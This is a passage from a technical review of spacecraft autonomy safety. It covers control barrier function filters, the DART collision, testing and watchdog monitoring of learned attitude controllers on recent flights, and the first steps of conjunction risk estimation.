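minimize ‖*u* − *u*(desired)‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* for every limit, with *u* within the thrusters' range

Each limit has its own *h* and can have its own α. Computers can solve this kind of problem, a quadratic program, quickly and reliably.

For the servicer, the stopping rule supplies the function:

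*h* = 2*a*(*r* − *r*(min)) − *v*²

As before, the craft can brake at *a* = 0.001 m/s² and must stay at least *r*(min) = 20 m from its target. *h* must include the closing speed because thrust changes speed at once but distance only later. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2021) derive a barrier of the same form and prove that a craft with limited thrust can always obey it, provided the assumed braking is available everywhere.

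If the servicer's closing acceleration is *u*, its range falls at the rate *v* and its closing speed grows at the rate *u*. Then d*h*/d*t* is −2*av* − 2*vu*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − *a*

Suppose α is 0.01 per second, the servicer is 100 m from the target, and the primary controller commands it to speed up at 0.0005 m/s². The filter's response depends on the servicer's current speed.

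| Closing speed | *h* (m²/s²) | Highest closing acceleration allowed | Command sent to the thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.12 | 0.0020 m/s² | 0.0005 m/s², as requested |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.07 | 0.00017 m/s² | 0.00017 m/s² |
| 0.35 m/s | 0.0375 | −0.00046 m/s² | Brake at 0.00046 m/s² |
| 0.40 m/s | 0 | −0.001 m/s² | Full braking |

The filter cuts the requested acceleration by two-thirds even though the servicer, at 0.30 m/s, is in no immediate danger. An explicit switching filter that predicted the motion one second ahead would let the request through. If the primary controller kept commanding the same acceleration, that filter would not intervene for about 73 seconds, until the servicer was 77 m away and closing at 0.34 m/s. It would then brake at full power.

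α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 0.30 m/s, an α of 0.1 per second would allow any acceleration the thrusters could produce, while an α of 0.001 would require braking at 0.00088 m/s², close to the maximum. All of these values are safe in the idealized mathematics. In practice, a high α leaves less room for errors and delays, and a low α slows the mission.

### What the guarantee depends on

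A barrier function comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof applies to a model of the spacecraft. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review, lists the assumptions behind one such filter's guarantee: a correct model of the motion, disturbances within a known bound, correct actuator limits, and a set of backup states that engineers have verified. The evidence for that filter came from a ground test platform, and the review adds that using the method to capture a satellite would also require models of contact and momentum.

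If the servicer's thrusters deliver 20 percent less thrust than the filter's model specifies, at 100 m and 0.40 m/s the filter correctly commands full braking, but *h* falls below zero anyway. The optimization still labels its command safe because that model uses the full thrust.

A proof can also contain mistakes about actuators, as the one in the 2021 docking paper does. To show that the craft can always stay within the shrinking speed limit, the proof compares the thrusters' force of 1 newton with an acceleration of 0.29 m/s². A force of 1 newton accelerates a 12 kg craft at 0.083 m/s², so the thrusters do not meet the printed condition. The conclusion still holds because the 10 m/s cap keeps the craft far slower than the 41 m/s that the proof assumes.

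The basic theory also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but flight computers act in steps. If full braking began one second late at 0.40 m/s, the servicer would stop 0.4 m inside the 20 m line, and a ten-second delay would put it 4 m inside. Designers can cover this overshoot with a buffer if they know the longest possible delay.

A spacecraft can be able to meet each of several limits separately but not all of them at once. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a small satellite that must turn to keep its sensor away from the Sun, its antenna toward a ground station, its solar panel lit and one side cool. When these demands conflict, the filter's quadratic program has no solution, so the filter has no command to send.

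McQuinn and colleagues solve this with slack variables, which are allowances for breaking soft constraints. Each allowance adds a penalty to the quantity the filter minimizes. They suggest multiplying the square of the allowance by a number as large as 10¹², so that the filter breaks a limit only when it has no alternative. At least one limit must have no allowance. This ensures the filter always produces a command, although the command may break a limit.

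### DART and the shared navigation error

A filter works from the estimated state, so an error in that estimate can disable it completely. NASA's DART spacecraft, which collided with its target in 2005, had a collision avoidance function that served as a runtime monitor. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains why that function failed.

DART's main GPS receiver measured velocity with a steady error of about 0.6 m/s. When the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the navigation software discarded its estimate and started again from the faulty velocity. A late change to one setting also made the software give too much weight to its own estimates, so they drifted away from the measurements instead of settling on the right values. The software restarted its estimate about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. Simulations before launch had not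 revealed the problem because they modeled a receiver that measured velocity perfectly.

A video sensor was supposed to take over close to the target satellite. It could already supply the direction to the satellite, but it would supply the distance only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. After that, it steered straight at the satellite because it had an accurate direction but no accurate distance.

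The collision avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. According to these data, DART was 130 m from the target and retreating at 0.3 m/s at the moment of collision, when it was actually closing at 1.5 m/s. People on the ground had noticed the unusual propellant use but could not intervene because DART had no way to receive commands. The collision came almost four minutes before DART began its retirement maneuvers, although Reesman and Rogers give the reverse order.

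Neither a control barrier function nor a wider keep-out zone would have helped DART. Given DART's estimates, the servicer's filter would pass any command the thrusters could carry out. Running the safety function in separate software is not enough if it relies on the same faulty estimate as the controller. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this type use collision-sensing equipment that is completely independent of the primary navigation sensors. They also criticized the failure analysis for considering what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working and performed badly.

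A navigation system usually reports the uncertainty in its position and velocity estimates as a covariance, a matrix that describes the size and shape of that uncertainty. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* warns that a covariance does not by itself provide the error bound that the filter needs. The covariance describes how widely errors are likely to spread but sets no maximum. The navigation software also calculates it from its own assumptions, so a sensor with an unmodeled error can produce an estimate that is both wrong and apparently precise.

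### The cost of caution

A robust filter builds worst-case margins for disturbances into the barrier condition, so it usually keeps the craft farther from the boundary than necessary. This may matter little for a satellite that only has to keep its distance, but a docking craft has to operate right next to the boundary, so too large a margin could prevent it from docking.

Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, found conditions under which a craft stays safe and reaches its target despite any disturbances within given bounds. In their simulation, a craft in low Earth orbit had to dock at 0.07 to 0.12 m/s, with a sideways error of at most 3 cm. It docked after 1,153 seconds at 0.11 m/s. The thrusters could accelerate the craft at 0.082 m/s² along each axis, but the barrier for the approach relied on only 0.057 m/s², leaving the rest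 for orbital motion and disturbances.

The guarantee requires the range of acceptable docking speeds to be wider than twice the largest unexplained drift in position. Breeden and Panagou set that drift at 0.001 m/s. With a range 0.05 m/s wide, the guarantee would fail at a drift of 0.025 m/s, and DART's velocity error was 24 times as large. Breeden and Panagou note that a narrower margin needs a faster control cycle, and leave controllers with fixed update cycles to later work.

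Some of this caution comes from how engineers construct the barrier. The simplest barriers use a single braking figure for the whole mission, set by the place where braking is weakest. In their paper on robust barriers, Breeden and Panagou acknowledge that this can be too conservative and offer two less restrictive designs. One accounts for known forces, such as gravity, which changes with altitude. The other simulates an escape maneuver from the craft's current position, which recovers more of the safe set but takes more computing.

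Newer designs try to reduce unnecessary intervention. *Cascaded Control Barrier Function Method for Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a new barrier with an established type for rendezvous inside an approach corridor. Both kept the simulated craft in the corridor, but with the new barrier it reached the docking region faster and spent less time along the corridor's edge. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes a method for robots in general that leaves the primary controller alone as long as a certified recovery mode remains within reach, instead of filtering at the boundary. Engineers then need an accurate model only of the recovery mode, but the method still depends on switching to it in time.

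### Guardrails at the level of waypoints

How cautious a filter must be also depends on where it sits in the control hierarchy. Hobbs and colleagues place waypoints, the positions a craft should pass through, between the mission plan and the detailed trajectory. The filters in the docking comparison act at the lowest level, on thrust, but engineers can also put a filter higher up to check each proposed waypoint.

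A waypoint guardrail has to allow for everything that could go wrong before the next waypoint. In Carer and Abdin's inspection study, a typical velocity error adds about 9 m of drift over a 30-minute coast. A guardrail that checked only once per coast would have to add those 9 m to the keep-out distance. It would then reject a waypoint 25 m from the target, even though the servicer's keep-out distance is 20 m. A thrust filter that received a new measurement every second would have to allow for only 5 mm of drift between checks, plus any measurement error.

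The response is also coarser. A thrust filter can trim a command slightly, as in the servicer example, while a guardrail that only accepts or rejects waypoints has to refuse a whole leg. However, the guardrail doesn't need to run as often, and people can easily understand a list of approved positions. A mission can use both, with coarse checks on the plan and fine checks on the thrust.

### When a latch blocks a recovery

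Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that a latched safe hold can suppress even a capable controller. The study tested a learned controller that adapts to damaged actuators, such as one that pushes the opposite way from its command. The controller has to infer the fault from the craft's motion, and in the meantime the craft may move in the wrong direction. If a monitor classifies this motion as a loss of control and latches the craft into a safe hold, the controller can't finish its recovery.

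As a remedy, the runtime mechanism gives the controller a deadline to recover and steps in only if the controller misses it. Shojaei set the deadline with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to bound the next one.

Suppose that engineers simulate 99 successful recoveries, and the 95th shortest takes 40 seconds. If the next recovery comes from the same mix of situations, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. The probability that it takes no more than 40 seconds is therefore at least 95 percent. In general, with *n* recoveries and an accepted miss rate δ, the deadline is the recovery time at position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the list sorted from shortest to longest. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Shojaei's work uses "split" conformal prediction, which sets the bound with data that were not used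 to build the predictor.

With the deadline and a rule that accounts for the controller's adaptation, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous in simulation, and the mechanism still caught failures to recover. The 94.5 percent measures the controller's freedom to act, not its safety.

A recovery deadline also doesn't establish that the craft can safely wait that long. If the servicer were 100 m from the target, approaching at 0.40 m/s, and coasted for 40 seconds before braking, it would stop 4 m from the target instead of 20 m. Engineers need a separate calculation to show that the backup controller can still save the craft when the deadline expires.

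The probability holds only if future faults resemble the simulated ones. Shojaei's controller recovered from 97.8 percent of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4 percent of those that changed an actuator's strength, when the faults were within the range it was trained on. A retrained version recovered from 57 to 67 percent of faults outside that range. Recovery times from familiar faults would be a poor basis for setting a deadline for unfamiliar ones. The probability is also an average over many cases, so recovery from one type of fault could miss the deadline much more often than recovery from another.

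Researchers have also begun to put conformal bounds inside filters. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use them to restrict an agent's choices when its perception may be wrong. This addresses the weakness that DART exposed, but only for kinds of error that the calibration data contain. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, warn that inserting bounds on a learned motion model's error into a barrier function does not preserve the safety guarantee. In any such combination, a new filter changes where the craft goes, so errors recorded under the old controller may no longer be representative.

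### Run times on space processors

A filter is useful only if it finishes before the next command is due. Processors for space are often slower than those on the ground, because chips that withstand radiation take years to develop. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed several optimizing filters on three commercial boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. The filters enforced six limits on a simulated inspection craft. They estimate that such a craft needs at most ten commands per second, which leaves at least 100 milliseconds for each.

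The table gives times for the filters alone, in milliseconds. "Typical" is the average of the middle half of the runs, and ranges cover different boards, starting states and solver settings.

| Filter | Radiation-tolerant: typical | Slowest | Commercial: typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.8–6.9 | 148 |
| Implicit, 2 points on the backup path | 0.5 | 0.81 | 5.6–35 | 543 |
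| Implicit, 20 points on the backup path | 5.4–5.6 | 9.2 | 12–22 | 64 |
| Discrete-time, with a nonlinear solver | 3.9–15 | 60,000 | 14–36 | 579 |

The radiation-tolerant processor was faster partly because it ran compiled C++, while the commercial boards ran Python. The neural network that acted as primary controller added little computing time, at most 0.2 milliseconds on the radiation-tolerant processor and 5.3 milliseconds on the commercial boards.

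Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every filter except the discrete-time one runs fast enough for real-time control. The typical run times support this, but two of the slowest runs do not. An explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on a commercial board and an implicit filter once took 543, both in tests that included states outside the safe set. The 543-millisecond figure may come from mislabeled data, since the other numbers in its row closely match those of the discrete-time filter. Even so, the slowest run matters more than the average, because a command may be late just when the craft most needs to brake.

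Checking fewer points on the backup path saves time but can miss a violation. With 10 seconds between points, a craft moving at 1 m/s covers 10 m unchecked. The discrete-time filter has a more serious problem. It usually finished within 15 milliseconds on the radiation-tolerant processor, but in some cases its solver was still running when the test cut it off after a minute. A flight version would need a time limit and a safe command to use if the solver doesn't finish in time.

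The study leaves tests of radiation-hardened processors to future work. These processors are the most resistant kind and suit long missions and higher orbits.

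## How are learned controllers tested and monitored?

Engineers test learned controllers directly as well as using runtime assurance, which can stop a bad controller from causing harm but doesn't improve its performance. If a filter has to override most of the controller's commands, the spacecraft stays safe but accomplishes little. Some engineers also add a watchdog, software that estimates in flight whether the controller is performing well or is operating outside the conditions they validated it for.

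Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. A neural network controls a simulated spacecraft, a formula called a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise its score over thousands to millions of simulations. Engineers then usually freeze the network, so that the same input always produces the same output. These networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each (Hobbs et al., 2026), but even a small, frozen network is hard to verify.

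### Why verification is hard

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin, carried one such network in 2025. According to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the network receives 39 numbers once a second, including the pointing error, the rotation rates and the wheel speeds, and returns a torque for each of the satellite's three reaction wheels. Its three hidden layers of 64 units contain about 11,000 adjustable numbers, or weights.

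The satellite's conventional controller is essentially one formula. It multiplies the pointing error by one constant and the rotation rate by another, then adds the results. An engineer can see that raising the first constant makes the satellite turn harder, and can use standard theory to predict when the motion will settle. None of the network's 11,000 weights has such a clear meaning. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory see the same problem with a network they trained for a robot on the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) calls mathematical analysis vital for such expensive machines, but acknowledges that reinforcement learning does not yet allow the same level of formal verification.

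Testing every input is impossible, since just ten values for each of InnoCube's 39 inputs would give 10³⁹ combinations. Formal verification tries to cover whole ranges of inputs at once by calculating a region guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce. To verify a flight, the analysis must then calculate every state those outputs could lead to, feed these states back into the network, and repeat this for each control cycle. The calculated region is usually somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess tends to grow with each cycle. Eventually the region includes unsafe states that the spacecraft could never reach, and the proof fails. This is one reason the methods work only for small sets of states and short periods, whereas a 15-minute experiment on InnoCube takes 900 control cycles.

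Like the proof behind a control barrier function, a proof about a network applies only to a model of the spacecraft. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behavior the simulation-to-reality gap. InnoCube's training simulation left out several problems with the real reaction wheels. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after it was switched on. At low speeds, the wheels sometimes didn't respond, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

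The Würzburg team had trained its network with domain randomization, which varies the simulation from one training run to the next. They changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent about each axis, and also varied its orbit, sensor noise and initial rotation. A network that works in many versions of a simulation is more likely to work in reality. However, engineers have to guess which properties to vary, and neural networks handle situations within the range of their training much better than situations outside it.

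The network can also change after testing. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) argues that no analysis before launch can characterize a network whose weights radiation has corrupted. Its example is a wildfire detector that was 94.2 percent accurate on the ground but might not be after such damage. The satellite in *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional solution to part of this problem, a file system that detects and repairs corrupted data. This protects the stored copy of a network, but errors can still occur in working memory while the network is running.

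### The test ladder

Hobbs and colleagues write that traditional spacecraft testing concentrates on whether code runs correctly on flight hardware, often using data recorded from a simulation. Recorded data isn't enough to test a controller, because each command the controller gives changes what it observes next. For example, a recording can't show that a satellite overshoots its target a little more with every correction. They therefore call for closed-loop tests, in which the controller's commands affect the simulated or real craft, at every stage.

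| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the controller | Poor designs, rare combinations of conditions that cause failure, badly chosen success criteria |
| Detailed simulation | Only the controller, but with models checked against spacecraft data | Effects of actuator limits, unexpected interactions between subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor as well | Timing problems, incompatible messages, excessive computing time |
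| Hardware in the loop | Also the attitude control electronics and reaction wheels | Interface faults, differences between the commanded and actual response |
| Physical emulation | Moving robots, often with real sensors | Sensitivity to noise, sensor problems, behavior during contact |
| Flight | Everything | Effects that every earlier stage left out |

Simple simulations are quick enough to run by the thousand, and engineers can use adaptive stress testing, which searches for conditions that make the controller fail instead of choosing them at random. Tests with flight hardware are more realistic but slower, so engineers run fewer of them. Before the flight that Hobbs and colleagues report, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. Eight tests can expose a faulty connection but provide little evidence about rare failures. Even a controller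 that failed 30 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of passing all eight.

Laboratories can emulate spacecraft motion with a platform on an air bearing, which turns almost without friction, or with robot arms or drones that follow the paths of simulated spacecraft. At a scale of 1,000 to 1, a positioning error of 1 cm in the laboratory becomes 10 m in the simulated orbit, so the controller has to cope with a lot of noise.

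Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, trained 20 neural networks to inspect a satellite and tested four of them with drones. Two of the four circled the satellite, and the other two found more efficient routes. A filter based on control barrier functions enforced the simulated spacecraft's limits, and a separate filter kept the drones from hitting each other or the walls. The networks and the spacecraft filter were robust to the disturbances in the laboratory. However, the drones followed trajectories that a computer had calculated from a model of orbital motion, so the tests could not reveal errors in that model.

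Other laboratories have different limits. The Naval Research Laboratory tested its network on a robot floating over a granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the robot could slide in two directions and turn about one axis. Movement in the third direction and rotation about the other two axes were not tested on hardware until the robot flew in the space station.

### The AFRL flight

Hobbs and colleagues applied the ladder to a network that flew on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite of roughly 10 by 20 by 30 cm, in low Earth orbit. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The chosen direction turned as the satellite orbited and at times pointed too close to the Sun. The network then had to set how far the sensor turned away.

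The network generated waypoints, which here are pointing directions rather than positions. The satellite's proven, conventional attitude control system carried out the turns and handled the fast corrections. The network therefore operated one level above InnoCube's and did not control the reaction wheels.

The team trained the network on a simple model of the satellite. They stress tested it on the same model, then moved to a more detailed simulation, the flight processor, and finally a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. They skipped physical emulation mainly because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data.

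The processor tests exposed two problems. The network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the command rate. The calculation of the waypoint commands also contained an error. Both problems concerned the connection between the network and the rest of the spacecraft, and neither required insight into the network's weights. Closed-loop tests can expose such problems, which tests of the network alone may miss.

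In orbit, the network held the sensor near the chosen direction while the Sun was far enough away, turned it aside as the Sun approached, and kept it outside the 45-degree zone throughout the test. The orientations simulated in the ground tests usually differed from those in flight by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after large turns.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the team reran the ground tests after the flight with the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. The agreement is still good evidence that the models represented the satellite's motion well. According to Hobbs and colleagues, ground tests before a flight can predict trends and bounds but not the exact path. A 5-degree error is acceptable when the limits are 30 and 45 degrees but would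 be far too large for a telescope.

The flight matches one that AFRL (2026) announced on July 28. Neither account mentions the other, but both describe a network trained by reinforcement learning that steered a CubeSat's orientation away from hazards, along with a watchdog and guardrails. The network in the paper also came out of an AFRL research program. The announcement adds that the team uploaded the network to a satellite already in orbit and carried out the demonstration within a single orbit.

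### How the BetterNet watchdog works

The watchdog on this flight, BetterNet, monitors the network's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers produce. Before the flight, the team recorded these activations in the more detailed simulation, along with whether the satellite met its pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. They then fitted a statistical model that relates the activations to the probability of meeting both requirements. In flight, the watchdog uses this model to predict performance from the current activations.

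It also calculates an outlier score, a form of out-of-distribution detection that measures how far the current situation lies from the data used to fit the model. If predicted performance and the outlier score are both low, the situation resembles simulated cases in which the network did badly. If the outlier score is high, even a favorable prediction is unreliable, because the model was fitted to few or no similar examples.

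The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement about 1,250 seconds into the test. BetterNet's predicted performance had begun to fall nearly six minutes earlier, and the outlier score stayed low. A watchdog built entirely from simulations therefore gave a useful warning on a real spacecraft.

But the network was working as intended. It stopped meeting the pointing requirement so that the sensor would stay away from the Sun. At some point it may have been unable to meet both requirements, because when the target is less than 15 degrees from the Sun, no direction is both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet predicted that the satellite would miss a requirement, but a low prediction doesn't distinguish a justified tradeoff from a bad decision. If the watchdog had been able to switch to a backup controller, it might have replaced a network that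 was working correctly.

A much simpler method might also have given the warning. In a frame that turns with the satellite's orbit, the Sun moves about 0.06 degrees per second, or 21 degrees in the 350 seconds between the warning and the loss of pointing. Suppose the Sun moved straight toward the target direction and the network gave up pointing only when it had to, with the Sun 15 degrees from the target. The Sun would have been about 36 degrees from the target when the prediction began to fall, and the satellite would already have been turning aside for about 150 seconds. Engineers could have calculated the conflict before the test from the satellite's orbit and the date. To show that BetterNet adds something, they would need to compare it with such a calculation or test it on failures that geometry can't predict.

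One flight also can't establish how often the watchdog raises false alarms or misses failures. Measuring the false alarm rate requires many periods in which nothing goes wrong, and measuring the miss rate requires many failures of different kinds. The outlier score was correctly low in a situation the team had simulated thoroughly, but the flight did not test whether the score would rise in an unfamiliar one.

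The watchdog may miss some unfamiliar situations. If a sensor has a steady error like the one in DART's GPS receiver, the network may receive numbers that are wrong but look ordinary, and its activations would look ordinary too. A watchdog that monitors only activations therefore complements an independent sensor but can't replace it.

### What shadow mode can test

According to AFRL, a watchdog can hand control to a backup system, but on this flight the watchdog and the guardrails ran in shadow mode, so the spacecraft recorded their outputs without acting on them. The network therefore avoided the Sun without their help.

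In shadow mode, a guardrail's commands never affect the spacecraft. This is a cautious way to introduce a safety function, since a faulty guardrail could itself send a harmful command. It also lets engineers count how often the guardrail would have intervened needlessly. But once the guardrail would have changed a command, the recorded flight may differ from the one that change would have produced, so the rest of the recording can't show whether the intervention would have worked. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation, or a later flight with the guardrail active, to test that.

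Hobbs and colleagues report the watchdog's results but leave a full analysis of the guardrails to a later paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The guardrail results may be uneventful, because the network stayed outside the 45-degree zone by itself and may have left the guardrails little to correct.

### Other flights

Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments have focused on orientation because turning a satellite involves three kinds of motion instead of six, which makes it easier to learn, and because mistakes are usually easier to survive. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact, whereas one that moves the wrong way may hit something.

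The table compares the AFRL test with the flights of InnoCube and the space station robot, and with a commercial demonstration that Shield AI (2026) announced in August.

| Flight | What the software commanded | Fallback | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIARY on Astrobee, May 2025 | Force and torque on a robot inside the space station | The standard controller, which took over once and held the robot's position | About 7 minutes |
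| InnoCube, October to December 2025 | Torques for three reaction wheels | Shutdown of the controller, leaving the satellite idle; never needed | Up to 15 minutes per experiment |
| AFRL CubeSat, 2026 | Pointing directions for a conventional controller | The watchdog and guardrails could not intervene | Within one orbit |
| Shield AI and Sedaro, 2026 | Spacecraft commands that balanced imaging, battery charge, pointing and the satellite's condition | A separate program had to approve commands | 24 hours |

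#### InnoCube

Before the first test of InnoCube's learned controller, operators limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second about each axis and lowered the permitted wheel speeds. The controller, a neural network, had trained without a rotation limit, so it might have exceeded the new one. The team flew it on October 30, 2025, with software that clipped its wheel commands. The controller turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and kept it within 1 degree of the target for the remaining 276 seconds.

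For later flights, the developers trained the network for another billion simulated time steps, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. They also penalized abrupt changes in torque so that the network would not stay under that speed by jerking the wheels back and forth. Operators can change a limit in a conventional safety monitor by sending a command, but changing a limit in a network may require new training and therefore new tests.

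InnoCube's monitor, the Safety Cage, runs alongside the controller and checks quantities such as wheel speed and rotation rate. If one exceeds its limit, the cage switches the controller off and the satellite stops issuing actuator commands until an operator resets it. This is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. The cage never had to intervene, so the flights are evidence that the network stayed within the limits, but they did not test the cage against a real violation.

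In two series of experiments in December, the network completed all 13 turns and held each target to within 1 degree. The wheel problems slowed it down, and in the series that repeated one turn, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. The gap between simulation and reality affected the network more during the turn than after it reached the target, which matters for a craft that has to avoid something while turning.

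The conventional controller settled to within 1 degree on only five of the same 13 turns. Djebko and colleagues do not present this as a fair comparison, because the conventional controller's designers had only needed an accuracy of about 17 degrees and had not tuned it for high performance. The accuracy figures for both controllers also depend on InnoCube's gyroscopes. The satellite had no star tracker to check its actual direction, so any gyroscope drift would have gone unnoticed.

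#### APIARY

The Naval Research Laboratory's experiment is the only one of the four with a reported fallback from a learned controller to a conventional one. On May 27, 2025, its network controlled Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that moves through the station's air with electric fans. The network commanded the total force and torque, and existing software converted these into commands for the fans. Astrobee completed an undocking, two rotations and several short translations.

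During the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold. The software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and the network docked the robot even though the ground had temporarily lost the signal.

Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's motion made the robot misjudge its position, but they could not determine the cause. If they are right, the backup controller relied on the same faulty position estimate as the network, a weakness that also contributed to DART's collision. Approaching another satellite would be a harder test of this fallback than holding still inside a cabin. The network was also less accurate than the standard controller in simulation, on the granite table and in the undocking on the station.

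#### Shield AI and Sedaro

The commercial demonstration lasted far longer but provides less evidence about neural networks. Shield AI's Hivemind software, originally developed to fly aircraft, managed a NOVI Space satellite that led a group with five virtual satellites. In 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands generated by Hivemind and approved by Sedaro's SAFE software. Shield AI calls Hivemind an AI pilot but does not state that a neural network produced the commands.

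SAFE evaluates decisions by simulating their consequences on board. This resembles the implicit monitors in runtime assurance, but applied to decisions about a whole spacecraft instead of single thruster commands. Sedaro reports that in an earlier test on NOVI hardware, SAFE ran 150 simulations covering the satellite's orbit, control system, flight software and power supply. Shield AI gives the number of commands approved but not the number rejected, so readers cannot tell whether SAFE prevented any mistakes or approved every command.

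### Which flight was first?

Several of these teams claim a first, and most of the claims are compatible because the systems controlled different things. AI software had controlled a spacecraft long before any of them. NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, carried Remote Agent, which used symbolic reasoning and planning rather than a learned controller.

Chapin and colleagues claim to be the first to control a free-flying robot in space, Astrobee, using reinforcement learning. Djebko and colleagues claim the first AI-based attitude controller in orbit, but Astrobee's network controlled orientation too and flew five months earlier, so their claim is true only if limited to satellites. An earlier project, HOPAS, planned to have a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but the complete system never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

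AFRL describes its flight as a shift from managing sensors and payloads to directly commanding a spacecraft's orientation. InnoCube's network had already controlled its satellite's orientation about nine months before AFRL's announcement, and more directly, because it commanded the wheels. The AFRL flight is distinctive because it combined a network that chose where to point with a watchdog that monitored the network's internal activations.

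On the satellite that Lupu and colleagues used, a network found the Moon in thermal images and conventional software turned the satellite toward it. The network handled only perception, so a mistake would have sent the controller a wrong target instead of a wrong torque. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes a separate Astrobee experiment in which a network suggested an initial trajectory and a conventional optimizer then enforced the safety constraints. A poor suggestion should mainly waste computing time, provided the optimizer checks its final answer or has a safe alternative when it finds no solution.

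### Training in orbit

Lupu and colleagues also trained their network on Earth with about 14 million ordinary images, then completed the training on the satellite's graphics processor, using thermal images from orbit and labels sent from the ground. They believe this was the first training on a graphics processor aboard a free-flying spacecraft, although earlier satellites had trained models on less powerful chips.

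Training on board undermines the test ladder because the finished network doesn't exist until the spacecraft is in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues expect most missions to keep training on the ground for now, and later to send up new versions as flight data accumulate. Engineers could test each version before using it. If training moves on board, Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to depend much more on watchdogs and guardrails. They leave the verification of continuous learning to other methods.

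A spacecraft could still wait for approval before using a retrained controller. InnoCube's controller fits in a file of about 105 kB, and a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second could send it to Earth in about a minute and a half. Engineers could test that exact version on the ground while the old one remained in control. This would not work for a controller that keeps changing as it flies, because the tested version would already be out of date.

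## How is collision risk estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

A servicer or an inspector approaches a known target, but most collision warnings concern an object that nobody planned to approach, such as a spent rocket stage, a piece of debris or another operator's satellite. A predicted close approach is called a conjunction. The two objects usually pass each other at more than 10 km/s, so operators have to use a forecast to decide, hours or days ahead, whether to move. They most often use the collision probability, or Pc, the calculated chance that the two objects will touch.

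### From tracking data to a warning

The main source of measurements is the US military's Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes that tracks objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbit. NASA (2026) notes in the latest edition of its collision avoidance handbook that most of these sensors also have other jobs, so operators can't simply order another measurement of an object that worries them.

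Software fits an orbit to the measurements of each object. It calculates what the sensors would have measured if the object had followed a trial orbit, then adjusts that orbit to minimize the differences from the real measurements, giving more weight to more accurate sensors. The result is a state estimate (a position and velocity at a given time) and its covariance matrix. The square root of each diagonal entry in the matrix is a standard deviation, σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent are smaller than σ.

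The software then propagates the estimate and its covariance forward to the time of closest approach. The uncertainty grows with time, partly because nobody can forecast exactly how solar activity will change the drag of the upper atmosphere. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) gives typical position uncertainties of hundreds of meters, growing to kilometers for forecasts made more than a week ahead.

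To find conjunctions, a US Space Force squadron moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's predicted path and lists every object that enters it. The ellipsoid measured 0.5 by 17 by 20 km for the NASA satellites studied in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019). The operator receives a warning in the standard format defined in CCSDS's *Conjunction Data Message* (2013). The warning contains both objects' states and covariances at closest approach.

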